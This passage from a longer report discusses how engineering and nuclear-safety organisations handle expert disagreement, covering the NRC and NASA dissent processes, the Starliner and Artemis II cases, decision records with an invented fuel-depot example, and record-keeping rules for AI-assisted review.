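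Cooke's weights can also be used on a panel of models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best score on every measure. A simple average did nearly as well when all the models were strong, but did worse when the panel included unreliable ones. An engineer who already knows which models are good may therefore gain little from the weights.

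Individual models still need checking. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave better estimates but that extra reasoning didn't always help. It recommends always correcting a model's ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to adjust the ranges until they contain the true answer as often as they should. This takes at least 15 such questions for each model and subject.

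In one respect, Cooke's method suits models better than people. A human expert may have the patience for only ten seed questions, which is why the weights can vary so widely. A model can answer thousands, so its score should be much more stable. But a human who hasn't seen a drill's log has to estimate, whereas a model's training data may have included the answer. A high score would then reflect memory, which doesn't help with assessing a future flood. The same problem could inflate models' scores in reproductions of published expert studies. Safer seed questions would come from unpublished plant records or from drills held after the model was trained.

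*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, treats simulated experts as a possible replacement for human experts or a supplement to them. It describes calibration against known outcomes as an unsolved problem, and groups of human experts disagree so much that even the human baseline is uncertain. A model could be useful as an extra proponent on the hose time, finding comparable drills and building a case for a longer time than anyone else has proposed. Ten copies of it shouldn't count as ten experts, because they would probably make most of the same mistakes.

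### Disputes that no weighting can settle

Weighting can only combine the answers experts give to the question they were asked. If nobody on the panel thinks of floating debris blocking the pump's intake, every estimate will omit it, and so will the average. Seed questions don't help much, because an expert can estimate hose times very well and still never think of debris. Proponents and outside reviewers are more likely to spot the omission. If one panel member spots it and the others disagree, that member needs a way to appeal, because giving more weight to a hose time that ignores debris would not help.

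A weighted average can also hide a factual question that someone could check. If the experts disagree because half of them believe the plant has a second hose store on the near side of the road, someone should go and see whether it does.

Other disputes are about values. The plant's acceptance criterion doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be that the tank will last long enough. Experts can estimate that the crew has a 30% chance of taking too long in a severe flood, but a good score on seed questions doesn't qualify them to decide whether a risk of 30%, or of 5%, is acceptable.

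## What happens when experts still disagree

Suppose the NRC accepts eight hours for connecting the hoses, but one of its reviewers still thinks a night crew in a flood would need nine and a half. The reviewer could let the matter drop, keep arguing with colleagues, or file a formal dissent, a documented disagreement that an organisation's rules require it to answer. The NRC and NASA have quite different systems for handling formal dissent.

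### Objecting to an NRC draft

Before the NRC issues a document, a list of people sign it to show that they concur. Someone who won't sign can file a non-concurrence, but only while the document is still a draft. NRC (2020) reserves this right for employees involved in the document: its author, its contributors, its reviewers and anyone on the list of signatories. Managers may let other employees use the process, but contractors can't. The employee must normally try to settle the matter informally first. After that, the process has five steps:

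1. The employee fills in a form with the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative. The employee can also ask for a written evaluation.
2. A programme manager checks that the case is eligible, and the employee's supervisor reads the objection and may comment on it.
3. A coordinator summarises the issues, the employee corrects the summary, and the coordinator drafts a response.
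4. The draft goes back to everyone on the list along with the objection, and people who have already signed may withdraw their signatures.
5. A senior executive, normally the one above the manager who will sign the document, approves the response. Except in rare cases, the manager can't sign until this has happened.

Sending the draft round again is probably the most valuable step, because it shows the objection to colleagues who may have signed without thinking about floods. The weakness is that nobody independent has to look at the dispute, and the executive who approves the response also manages the person who wants to issue the document.

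A member of the NRC staff filed a non-concurrence about the screening of inspection findings under the agency's new "more than minor" test. This process guarantees only that an objection reaches the people who make the final decision. The staff told the commissioners about the objection in the paper that proposed the changes, and the commissioners adopted the test anyway.

The employee can ask for the form to be released to the public, but managers decide. If the employee is eventually persuaded and signs, the final document doesn't mention the dispute, although the agency keeps the form. An employee can also ask to come off the list of signatories, in which case the final document names only people who agreed. The supervisor must tell the other signatories about the disagreement, but it doesn't count as a non-concurrence and there is no form.

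### Challenging a settled NRC position

Once the NRC has approved the uprate, the reviewer can file a differing professional opinion. Nearly all NRC employees can file one, as can contractors, whether or not they worked on the document (NRC, 2023). The filer describes the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if it isn't changed, and what the agency should do instead, and can suggest members for the panel that will examine the case. A manager may file for someone who wants to stay confidential, but the programme doesn't accept anonymous filings.

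The 2023 rules set a goal for each stage, and together the goals add up to 135 business days, or about six months.

| Stage | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening by the programme manager | 10 |
| An attempt at informal settlement | 10 |
| Appointment of a panel | 10 |
| The panel's review and report | 75 |
| The decision | 30 |

The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list of candidates if the filer provided a list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the filer's immediate or second-line supervisor. As far as possible, members should not have helped to form the position in dispute. The panel agrees with the filer on a summary of the issues and may not review anything beyond it. It can bring in outside experts, for example from a national laboratory. It should ignore the filer's qualifications and possible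 motives.

The panel is competent and independent, but it only makes recommendations. The director of the office that produced the document, or the head of the region if it came from there, normally decides whether to follow them. That person may have a position to defend, but must at least give reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to understand them.

A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The appeal doesn't require a new panel, and its result is final. Contractors can't appeal. Throughout the process, the filer must keep doing assigned work, even work that carries out the disputed decision.

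When the case closes, the NRC posts the file on an internal website and keeps it for 30 years. As with non-concurrences, the filer can request public release, but managers decide. The filer can also have their name removed from the public version.

### The NRC's faster timetable

In March 2026 the NRC shortened both processes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15, depending on their significance. The agency also cut its goal for differing professional opinions, which it had not always met, from 135 business days to between 11 and 21.

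A new screening tool ranks cases by significance for safety, and higher-ranked cases get more resources. Staff also check whether the agency has dealt with the same issue before. People assigned to a case now work only on it until it is finished, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs as before.

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow to resolve these disputes and that many of them were "not all that safety significant". Congress had already told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to keep a dissent's effect on schedules in proportion to the safety significance of the issue. At a workshop described by Lutz and Cole (2025) in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, former NRC officials also complained about delays. Some cases had dragged on for years, and the agency had given every case equal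 weight. Some filers only wanted their view on record and weren't trying to overturn the decision. But the same officials valued the process, and one former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it.

A better argument for speed is that the dissenter may be right. A differing professional opinion challenges a position already in force, so the reactor could run for six months at 3,300 megawatts with an undersized tank while the panel reviews the opinion.

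A shorter process can involve just as much work. Three panel members who each spend a tenth of their time on a case for 75 days put in a total of 22.5 working days. If they work on nothing else, they can put in 24 working days in eight days. Much of the time the NRC hopes to save may have been time when nobody was working on the case.

However, some work can't be sped up this way. The panel might need a night drill, a plant's old logs or a crew specialist who isn't free until next month. Under the 2023 rules, a filer could take ten business days just to comment on the summary of issues, which is nearly all the time allowed by the shortest new target. The same rules included a warning against a "schedule-driven process" and allowed extra time for complex cases.

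The screening tool could also go wrong, because a screener who accepts the eight-hour figure will think the reviewer's objection is minor. As with referrals, the screener needs to rank each objection by what the consequences would be if the dissenter were right.

The NRC tried the new process on two cases before adopting it. The cases took an average of 7.5 business days, 87% less than the old figure, but both were non-concurrences, so the pilots didn't test whether a panel can do its job in 21 days. The times also don't show how good the answers were. King says the reviews will be just as thorough, and that may be true. The NRC could check by comparing how often dissents change a decision, and how often filers appeal, before and after the revision.

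Such a comparison would take years, because staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. The small number also weakens the case for speed. Ten disputes can't account for much of the agency's total delay, though any one of them might hold up an important licence.

Disagreements among NRC staff may soon become more common, because the agency is working on 27 sets of new rules under a 2025 executive order and its staff are unlikely to agree about them all. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter of 18 September in which Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about these reforms, along with management's responses. The content of those responses would be better evidence of how thoroughly management considered the disagreements than the time it took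 to respond.

### Whether staff are willing to dissent

The number of filings doesn't show how many people disagreed. Ten cases a year could mean that the NRC's staff settle nearly everything informally, or that they are afraid to file. Surveys give some indication of which is more likely, but the most recent detailed one predates the new timetable.

In February 2020, 2,132 of the agency's 2,802 employees answered the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020). Only four of the 13 subjects covered drew fewer than half favourable answers, and the two dissent processes were among them. Senior and middle managers rated the processes much more favourably than other staff did. This matters because managers decide whether the processes need fixing, but the staff below them are most likely to need them.

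The inspector general's consultants also interviewed staff and managers. Some staff thought the processes had improved enough that they were no longer a problem. Some managers said that fear of reprisal used to be the main concern, but that tighter schedules could now cause disagreements about risk. The NRC has since tightened the schedule for dissent.

Older surveys asked about reprisal more directly. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that in 2012 about 15% of staff would not use the differing professional opinion programme, and nearly a fifth thought using it would harm a career. Only 61% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that this had risen to 64% by 2015. In the same survey, 20% had heard of somebody in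 the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, compares these results with a survey at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The NRC kept the plant shut until 2004, partly because of its safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the agency's dissent processes. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC because filing a formal dissent is a bigger step than raising a concern, so 69% is arguably the better result.

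The worst findings come from people who had used the programme. According to Utility Dive, a leaked version of an NRC study found that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of these users felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The NRC replied that it strongly believes in an open environment where people can speak up. Few people file, so there can't have been many respondents, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Their answers also don't prove that they were passed over. Even so, colleagues hear about these cases, and an engineer deciding whether to file will probably give more weight to what happened to the last person who filed than to a policy against reprisal.

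### NASA's separate technical authorities

NASA created its current system after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. The accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first planned to give selected engineers independent warrants to approve technical decisions. It later adopted a looser arrangement in which the project, its engineers, and its safety staff have separate reporting lines (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center).

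People in these separate lines are called technical authorities. They cover engineering, safety and health, and their authority comes from the NASA Administrator rather than the project manager. At Goddard, the engineering line starts with a project's lead systems engineer and goes up through the branch, division and directorate heads to the centre director. From there it goes to NASA's chief engineer, the associate administrator and finally the Administrator.

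An engineer who objects to a decision first takes the objection to a technical authority, who tries to settle it within the project. If that fails, the engineer can file a Formal Dissent. The two sides agree on exactly which points are in dispute, and each describes the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them. A manager then decides. A dissenter who still disagrees can take the dispute to the next level, and if necessary up to the Administrator. The technical authority must help the dissenter throughout and make sure the outcome is documented.

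This help is an advantage over the NRC's system, in which a junior engineer may have to argue against an office director largely alone. NASA's procedure also has fewer restrictions on who may use it. But it has no panel, so the dispute goes up through a series of managers who may know less about the subject at each level. These managers are also not fully independent. The lead systems engineer, at the lowest level, works on the project every day and may have helped make the decision. The Administrator, at the highest, is responsible for both safety and the launch schedule.

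In 2020 NASA renamed the procedure from "Dissenting Opinion" to "Formal Dissent", which makes it easier to distinguish from engineers' everyday disagreements. Hyde and colleagues want engineers to settle everyday disagreements within the project, but to file a formal dissent when a serious disagreement persists. They use "churn" to mean disputes that keep distracting a project after it has accepted a risk, most often because nobody filed a dissent to force a resolution.

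That is a sensible reason to file. But Hyde and colleagues also count it as churn when a dissenter goes through the whole process, loses and still disagrees. An organisation has to stop arguing at some point and act, but it shouldn't expect the dissenter to have changed their mind, and it should be ready to reopen the case if new evidence turns up.

### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. On the way, helium leaked from the propulsion system and five of the small thrusters that steer the capsule stopped working. The crew and flight controllers restarted most of them, and Starliner docked.

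NASA and Boeing then spent the summer working out how the astronauts should get home. Boeing was confident that Starliner could carry them safely. NASA was not sure how the thrusters would behave on the way down, and in August it decided to bring the capsule back empty. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

Based on an investigation report released in February 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though nobody was hurt. The report blames poor leadership and a damaged culture as well as faulty hardware and gaps in testing. Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Investigators had often stopped before finding the underlying cause, and managers had accepted some of the failures as unexplained.

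Accepting a risk normally means knowing roughly how large it is and deciding that the flight is worth it. Nobody could do that for a failure they didn't understand, because they couldn't say how likely it was to happen again, how many thrusters it might affect at once, or whether a thruster that recovered on one flight would recover on the next.

An engineer worried about the thruster failures could in principle have filed a Formal Dissent, but NASA expects a dissenter to bring data and a well-supported argument. An engineer who objects because nobody knows why the thrusters failed doesn't have that data either. In such cases, the people who want to fly should have to show that the failure is understood or that the crew would survive if it happened again.

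Some people interviewed for the report remembered shouting in meetings during the summer of 2024, and some said that opinions that didn't fit the preferred outcome got little attention. When the report came out, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that arguments over the crew's return had become unprofessional. He also said that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions.

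NASA had technical authorities, a written procedure and a ban on retribution throughout this period, but people still felt that their views were unwelcome. However, NASA did decide to bring Starliner home without its crew, against the manufacturer's judgement and to the embarrassment of a programme it badly wanted to succeed. Those who doubted the thrusters won the most important argument, though later and less pleasantly than they should have.

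### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the Moon at about 11 kilometres a second. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and slowly wears away, carrying heat off with it. When Orion came back from the uncrewed Artemis I flight in December 2022, pieces of charred Avcoat had broken off in more than 100 places, which NASA's models had not predicted.

After about two years of work, NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat. On Artemis I, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen out of the thickest part and then descended again, a manoeuvre called a skip entry. Between the two dips, the surface cooled enough for char to form more slowly, but the Avcoat underneath was still hot and producing gas. Where the material wasn't porous enough to let the gas escape, the pressure cracked it. Ground tests before the flight hadn't revealed the problem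 because they heated the samples more strongly than the flight did, which made the char more porous.

The heat shield for the next flight, Artemis II, was already attached to its capsule, and replacing it would have caused a long delay. NASA decided to keep it and change the route home, shortening the flight between entering the atmosphere and splashing down so that the gas would have less time to build up. An independent review team led by Paul Hill, a former flight director, agreed with NASA about the cause.

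Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, disagreed, arguing that NASA still couldn't predict when a crack would start or how far it would spread. If he was right, tests on small samples might not show how a whole heat shield would behave, and nobody could be sure that the new route reduced the risk enough. NASA maintained that its explanation fitted both the flight data and the new tests, and that the temperature inside the Artemis I capsule had stayed comfortable despite the damage.

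In January 2026, a few weeks before Artemis II was due to be ready for launch, Isaacman held a meeting at NASA's headquarters. Camarda and Danny Olivas, a materials specialist and former astronaut who had also raised concerns, questioned the agency's engineers with journalists in the room. The engineers presented their explanation of the cracks and tests of what would happen if large pieces of Avcoat came off altogether. They said the structure beneath would still protect the crew.

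Those tests are a form of bounding. They narrow the dispute to whether the engineers tested the worst plausible loss of Avcoat, which is easier to answer than whether anyone can predict each crack.

Olivas concluded that NASA understood the problem well enough to fly, but Camarda disagreed and continued to oppose the flight. Isaacman said he had full confidence in the heat shield and went ahead.

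Formal Dissent is a procedure for people inside NASA, so an outside critic like Camarda depended on the Administrator's willingness to listen. Isaacman deserves credit for inviting a determined critic and letting reporters watch. But the timing was poor, because the capsule was finished, the crew was trained, and the only alternative was a delay that might have lasted more than a year. People meeting at that stage can find a reason to stop, but it's too late to change the design cheaply. The same meeting in 2023 could have influenced which tests NASA ran.

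It is hard to say which of them was right given what they knew in January. One well-informed sceptic changed his mind after seeing the data, which is some evidence for NASA's position, but another saw the same data and did not, which is some evidence against it. Counting experts is no better a way to settle this than it is to settle the hose time. The main question was whether the tests with missing Avcoat covered the worst case, and two experts could reasonably differ about that.

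### Why a safe landing proves little

Artemis II brought its four astronauts home safely in April 2026, but that doesn't show that NASA was right about the heat shield and Camarda wrong. Camarda had argued that the risk was too high and too uncertain, which could be true even if a disaster was unlikely on any one flight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heat shield had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the crew if NASA was right and a 1 in 20 chance if the critics were. Almost anybody would refuse to launch at 1 in 20. But even then the crew would come home safely 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% if NASA was right. Someone who thought beforehand that each side was equally likely to be right should be about 51% confident in NASA after the landing:

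0.5 × 0.999 ÷ (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

That person would need to see 59 safe landings in a row to reach 95%. NASA will not fly this heat shield nearly that often, and it plans a more porous version for later missions.

Inspecting the recovered heat shield is much more informative than knowing that the crew survived, because it shows how much Avcoat broke off and where. Suppose NASA's model gives a 90% chance that the damage will stay below a certain level, while the critics' view gives only 30%. If the damage stays below that level, the same undecided person should become 75% confident in NASA's model. Heavier damage would count strongly against the model, even though the crew landed safely.

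This works only if both sides write down their predictions before the flight. Otherwise, they can too easily describe whatever the inspectors find as roughly what they expected. Even a nearly perfect heat shield would show only that the gas had not caused much cracking on that one flight, leaving doubt about how the shield would behave on a different route or if the material were slightly less porous.

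NASA has previously mistaken safe landings for evidence that a known problem was safe to fly with. Hot gas damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before the same kind of seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. Foam had fallen off the shuttle's fuel tank many times before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia. Each time a shuttle came back, the damage seemed a little more normal, although nobody had shown that it was safe.

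The same problem arises with Starliner, which landed intact without its crew. The astronauts would probably have survived on board, but that doesn't mean NASA should have let them fly in it. In August 2024, NASA couldn't fully explain the capsule's thruster problems and had another way to bring the crew home, so the cautious choice was reasonable given what it knew. A crash wouldn't have proved the decision right either, though many people would have thought it did.

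For the uprated reactor, the outcome will be even less useful as a guide, because the plant may never have a flood bad enough to test the hose time. To judge the NRC's decision, someone would need to know what evidence the agency had, what the dissenting reviewer said and how the agency answered.

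## What the record of a decision must contain

If the NRC's file on the uprate contains only the words "eight hours accepted", a signature and a date, nobody will be able to judge the decision later. A fuller record lets another specialist start from the same drill logs, retrace the decision and find the step where they would have chosen differently. It also makes someone answerable, because it shows who made a particular judgement and what they knew at the time.

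The people who run the plant need the record too. Suppose the NRC accepts eight hours on the condition that the owner keeps a second set of hoses on the near side of the road. Six years later, a manager who has never heard of the dispute wants to use the shed that holds those hoses for something else. The condition will protect the plant only if someone has copied it from the record into the plant's procedures and made a named person responsible for it.

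The record should also show when to reopen the question. If a decision relies on a crew of six connecting the hoses in eight hours, the eight-hour figure is no longer safe to use once the plant cuts its night shift to four. Whoever plans the shifts is unlikely to realise this unless the record lists crew size as something the decision depends on.

### The fields and the reasons for them

The record should begin with the question, in words both sides accept, because the losing side often says later that the dispute was about something else. Each side then states its position and lists its evidence, including the version of each document. The losing side's evidence matters as much as the winner's, because a later specialist will want to know whether the decision-maker saw it.

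If software contributed to the decision, the record must contain its full output, the model version and the inputs. Saving the prompt is not enough, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day and vendors retire old models. The inputs also show what information the model was not given.

The record should next give the specialist's own first assessment, made before they saw the machine's conclusion, and the time they made it. Making this assessment first may improve the specialist's judgement, and recording it lets a later reader compare it with the final decision. The decision follows, with reasons that answer the losing side's best argument. Any remaining dissent should be in the dissenter's own words.

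The last fields are the conditions, the events that should reopen the question, and the specialist's name and competence. "Chartered engineer, 25 years' experience" is too vague for the competence field, which should show why this person was qualified to judge this question, whether they had a stake in the answer, and who authorized them to decide.

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose a similar record for AI-drafted safety work on medical devices. The record for each hazard or risk control has eleven fields, including its source evidence, its assumptions, the reviewer's decision, a short justification and a history of changes. In their example, a model flags the risk that a late alarm on an infusion pump could leave a patient without enough medicine. The assumptions field lists the assumption that staff rely on the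 alarm as their main signal of a blockage, which a reviewer can check on a ward. When a requirement changes, the software finds every hazard linked to it, along with reviewers' earlier decisions, and an expert must approve any update.

That would make reopening a question much easier. But the eleven fields don't include a first assessment, a dissent or the reviewer's competence. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested the system.

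### A record for the overfilling tank

The fuel depot's design passes if, when the automatic trip has failed, operators fail to respond to the high-level alarm less than one time in five. A complete record of that dispute might look like this (the names, dates and data are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When the trip on tank 7 fails, do operators also fail to respond to the high-level alarm more than one time in five? Both sides accepted this wording on 2 March 2026. |
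| Analyst's position | No. They miss about one in ten. Evidence: 60 unannounced alarm tests, day and night, with 5 missed. |
| Reviewer's position | Yes. Allow no credit, because the alarm and the trip read the same level gauge. Evidence: instrument drawing, revision D. |
| Machine's output | Review tool, version 4.2, run on 27 February. Inputs: risk calculation (revision C) and alarm test log. Full output on file: "Alarm credit of 0.1 is consistent with the test log. No finding." |
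| First assessment | 3 March, 09:40, before opening the machine's output: "The tests cover inattentive operators but not a stuck gauge. If there is only one gauge, I expect 0.5 or worse. Need the failure history." |
| Decision | 5 March. Use 0.55. The current design fails, at 0.000275 fires a year against a limit of 0.0001. It passes if the alarm has its own gauge. |
| Reasons | A stuck gauge caused 11 of the company's 22 recorded trip failures and would have silenced this alarm every time. The analyst's 0.1 applies only to the other half, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1. The reviewer's figure ignores that half. With a separate gauge, the figure returns to about 0.1. Even a pessimistic reading of the tests gives only 0.17. |
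| Remaining dissent | Reviewer: "In a power dip, dozens of alarms sound at once and operators could miss far more. I would require a second automatic trip." Answer: few other alarms sounded during the depot's two past overfills. Two events are thin evidence, hence the second reopening trigger. |
| Conditions | Fit a separate gauge of a different type before the first filling (maintenance manager). Run unannounced alarm tests every month (shift manager). |
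| Reopen if | Operators miss 5 or more of any 24 consecutive tests; or they miss a real high-level alarm; or the overfill rate, trip failure rate or ignition probability rises above its value in revision C. |
| Decided by | R. Osei, instrument engineer, 14 years in tank gauging. Took no part in the design. Authority: depot director, under the site's review procedure. |

The inputs row explains the model's mistake. Nobody had given the model the instrument drawing, so it could not identify the shared gauge. Without that row, a later reader might conclude that the model is bad at this kind of question, or might never find out why it missed the problem.

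The pessimistic 0.17 comes from the 60 tests. If operators missed 17% of alarms on average, the chance of their missing five or fewer in 60 would be only about one in twenty.

The first trigger could be due to chance. Operators who really miss one alarm in ten would still miss five or more out of 24 about one time in twelve. The depot would then hold a meeting it didn't need, which seems reasonable in exchange for finding out if the crew has become less alert.

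A record like this takes perhaps an hour to write once the work is done, and that hour would be wasted on a dispute that can't change the result.

### American rules on nuclear and engineering records

Since 1970, *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations has required American nuclear plants to keep records of design checks. Somebody other than the original designer must verify the design of safety-related equipment, though both may work for the same organisation. The verifier can review the design, repeat the calculation by another method or run tests. If the verifier relies on tests alone for a particular feature, they must include a test of a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. The rule covers equipment rather than crews, but by the same standard six hose drills in good weather would be a weak test of a crew.

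Appendix B requires the owner to keep the results of reviews and tests, along with the qualifications of the people involved, and to be able to retrieve them. Test records must identify who recorded the data, what they found, whether it was acceptable and what anyone did about defects. Appendix B does not expressly require a record of the losing argument, the reviewer's reasons or any dissent. It applies to the owner and its contractors, so it doesn't govern what the NRC's reviewers write down.

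In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, an alternative that applicants could choose if they met certain conditions. Its quality requirements would depend on how much each piece of equipment matters to safety, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Lighter records would be sensible for equipment that matters little to safety, such as a car park drain. But someone could rely on a disputed assumption to class equipment as unimportant, and that assumption would then get a lighter record too.

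Since May 2024, engineers who seal work in North Carolina have had to be able to prove that they were in responsible charge of it. The North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct* lists calculations, drawings and specifications among the records they must keep. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they know the work. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that the change lets engineers take charge of work by subcontractors as well as employees, but requires them to keep records of how they did so.

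Tripp, the state licensing board's lawyer, also reprints a former board member's ten-question test of responsible charge. One question is whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand the details, and few project files would contain enough information to answer it.

The rule doesn't mention AI, but the board's staff apply it to AI-assisted work. Evans (2026), the board's assistant executive director, adds "data inputs and outputs" to the records an engineer should keep in the presentation *Rules of Professional Conduct*. For the fuel tank, that addition would cover the machine's output row, but not the first assessment or the dissent.

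### The EU AI Act

European law concentrates on the AI system. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked and spot risks. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes. A separate article, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the system.

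None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and parts of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Machinery has moved out of the main high-risk regime, and similar requirements should follow under machinery law by August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

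Many engineering review tools will probably never fall under these duties. AI in a regulated product or in critical infrastructure generally counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term to exclude systems whose only purpose is to assist users or automate work. A tool that summarises a licence application seems to fit that exclusion. A tool that searches for hazards is harder to classify, but an engineer's desktop software is not usually a component of the plant it analyses.

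Even where the Act applies, the logs it requires seldom have to identify the person who checked the output. A manufacturer, for example, won't have to log who accepted a model's hazard rating. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where a police force will have to log who verified a match.

### Attaching a challenge to a claim

A record in a separate file is easy to overlook. Someone who reads "fires from overfilling stay within the limit" in the depot's safety case should see, in the same place, that a reviewer challenged it. Since its 2021 edition, the standard for Goal Structuring Notation has included symbols for such challenges, which safety engineers often call defeaters. The author draws the challenge as a separate element and links it to the part of the tree it applies to.

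A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them. At the depot, the reviewer could have attacked the claim by showing that operators at a similar site miss three alarms in ten, or the evidence by showing that someone left missed tests out of the log. The reviewer instead accepted the log and attacked the reasoning, because tests with a working gauge can't show what happens when the gauge sticks.

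An answer is another claim, attached to the challenge, with its own evidence. For the depot, it would be "the alarm has its own gauge", supported by the installation record and a test. If the answer holds, the original claim stands and readers can still see the whole exchange. If nobody can answer the challenge, the author marks the original claim as defeated, and every claim above it in the tree fails unless it has other support.

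The tree doesn't normally show who judged the answer good enough, or when, so the challenge should include a reference to the decision record. Authors can also misuse the notation. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that researchers increasingly use language models to write defeaters. This is a good use for them, but a model can produce forty trivial challenges as easily as one serious one, and a safety case with forty answered challenges looks well tested even if nobody has asked about the gauge.

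### Telling careful work from unread output

Suppose two engineers submit identical hazard tables for the same pump. One spent two days going through a model's draft with a team and found nothing to change. The other approved the draft without reading it. Nobody can tell from the tables which engineer reviewed the draft. Adding a column of reasons wouldn't help much, because a model can write both the reasons and a first assessment after the decision.

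Software that claims to recognise machine-written text is unreliable. Even a correct result would not show whether someone examined the content, which is what matters, because a careful engineer may well have used a model to tidy up the wording. Some kinds of evidence that someone examined the content are harder to fake than others.

A first assessment is more convincing if the review system stores and locks it before releasing the machine's conclusion. The system can also send a digital fingerprint of the text to an outside service, which makes later changes detectable. This proves that the text existed at 09:40 on 3 March, but not that Osei wrote it, since Osei could have asked another chatbot for it.

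An edit history shows which files the specialist opened, how long they were open, and what the specialist changed. If someone approved a 200-row table eleven minutes after first opening it, they spent at most an average of 3.3 seconds on each row, which isn't enough to review it. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the file may have been open while the specialist was at lunch. If managers start to reward long review times, more people will leave files open without reviewing them.

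The most convincing evidence that a specialist did the work is in records other people keep. Osei's request for the failure history is in the maintenance department's inbox, and the gate log shows whether the reviewer visited the tank. Faking these records would take several people, or about as much effort as doing the work. Questioning the specialist also works. An engineer who can explain without notes why the figure is 0.55, and what would make it 0.3, has understood the problem, even if they only learned it the night before.

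Software logs alone will miss most of this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are insufficient because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes also logging when authority passes between person and machine, when a person exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. These additions would be useful, but the paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process and a legal case about an airline's chatbot. Neither example shows whether busy reviewers would fill in the log honestly or record oversight of a table they had approved without reading.

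### Candour and lawsuits

The strongest practical objection to full records is that people will be less honest in them. In American civil cases, each side can usually obtain the other's relevant documents, so a claimant's lawyer could read a jury a reviewer's comment such as "I doubt anyone could get through that water." Cautious companies therefore teach their engineers to write as little as possible. The substantive discussion then happens by phone, and little of it reaches the record.

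This is a real drawback, but keeping a thin record doesn't make the doubts disappear. The Boeing employee who questioned pilots' reaction times did so in a message to a colleague, which came out after the crashes. Boeing would have been in a better position if it had also had a record of someone taking the question seriously and answering it with tests. In a negligence case, a recorded doubt is evidence of care if there is a good answer beside it. Without an answer, it is evidence of carelessness, but the company's main problem is then that it left the doubt unanswered.

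Engineers in North Carolina also have limited freedom to leave a serious doubt out of the record because it might look bad in court. Without records, they can't easily prove they were in responsible charge of the work. The North Carolina Administrative Code also requires professional reports to be truthful and to include all relevant information, so omitting the doubt could itself be misconduct.

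Organisations can protect candour in discussion and still keep a full record of the result. People should be free to think aloud in a meeting without a record of who suggested what. Each side then writes or approves its final position, including any remaining doubt, and only that goes into the record. Edit histories are harder to handle, because the drafts that show an engineer did the work also preserve half-formed worries. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep the times and the changes to the machine's output, but not every keystroke.

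Lawmakers could also limit how courts use these records. American law already bars the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection for safety reviews might produce franker records, but people injured by a bad decision would find it harder to prove their case.

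## Why specialists approve machine conclusions they have not examined

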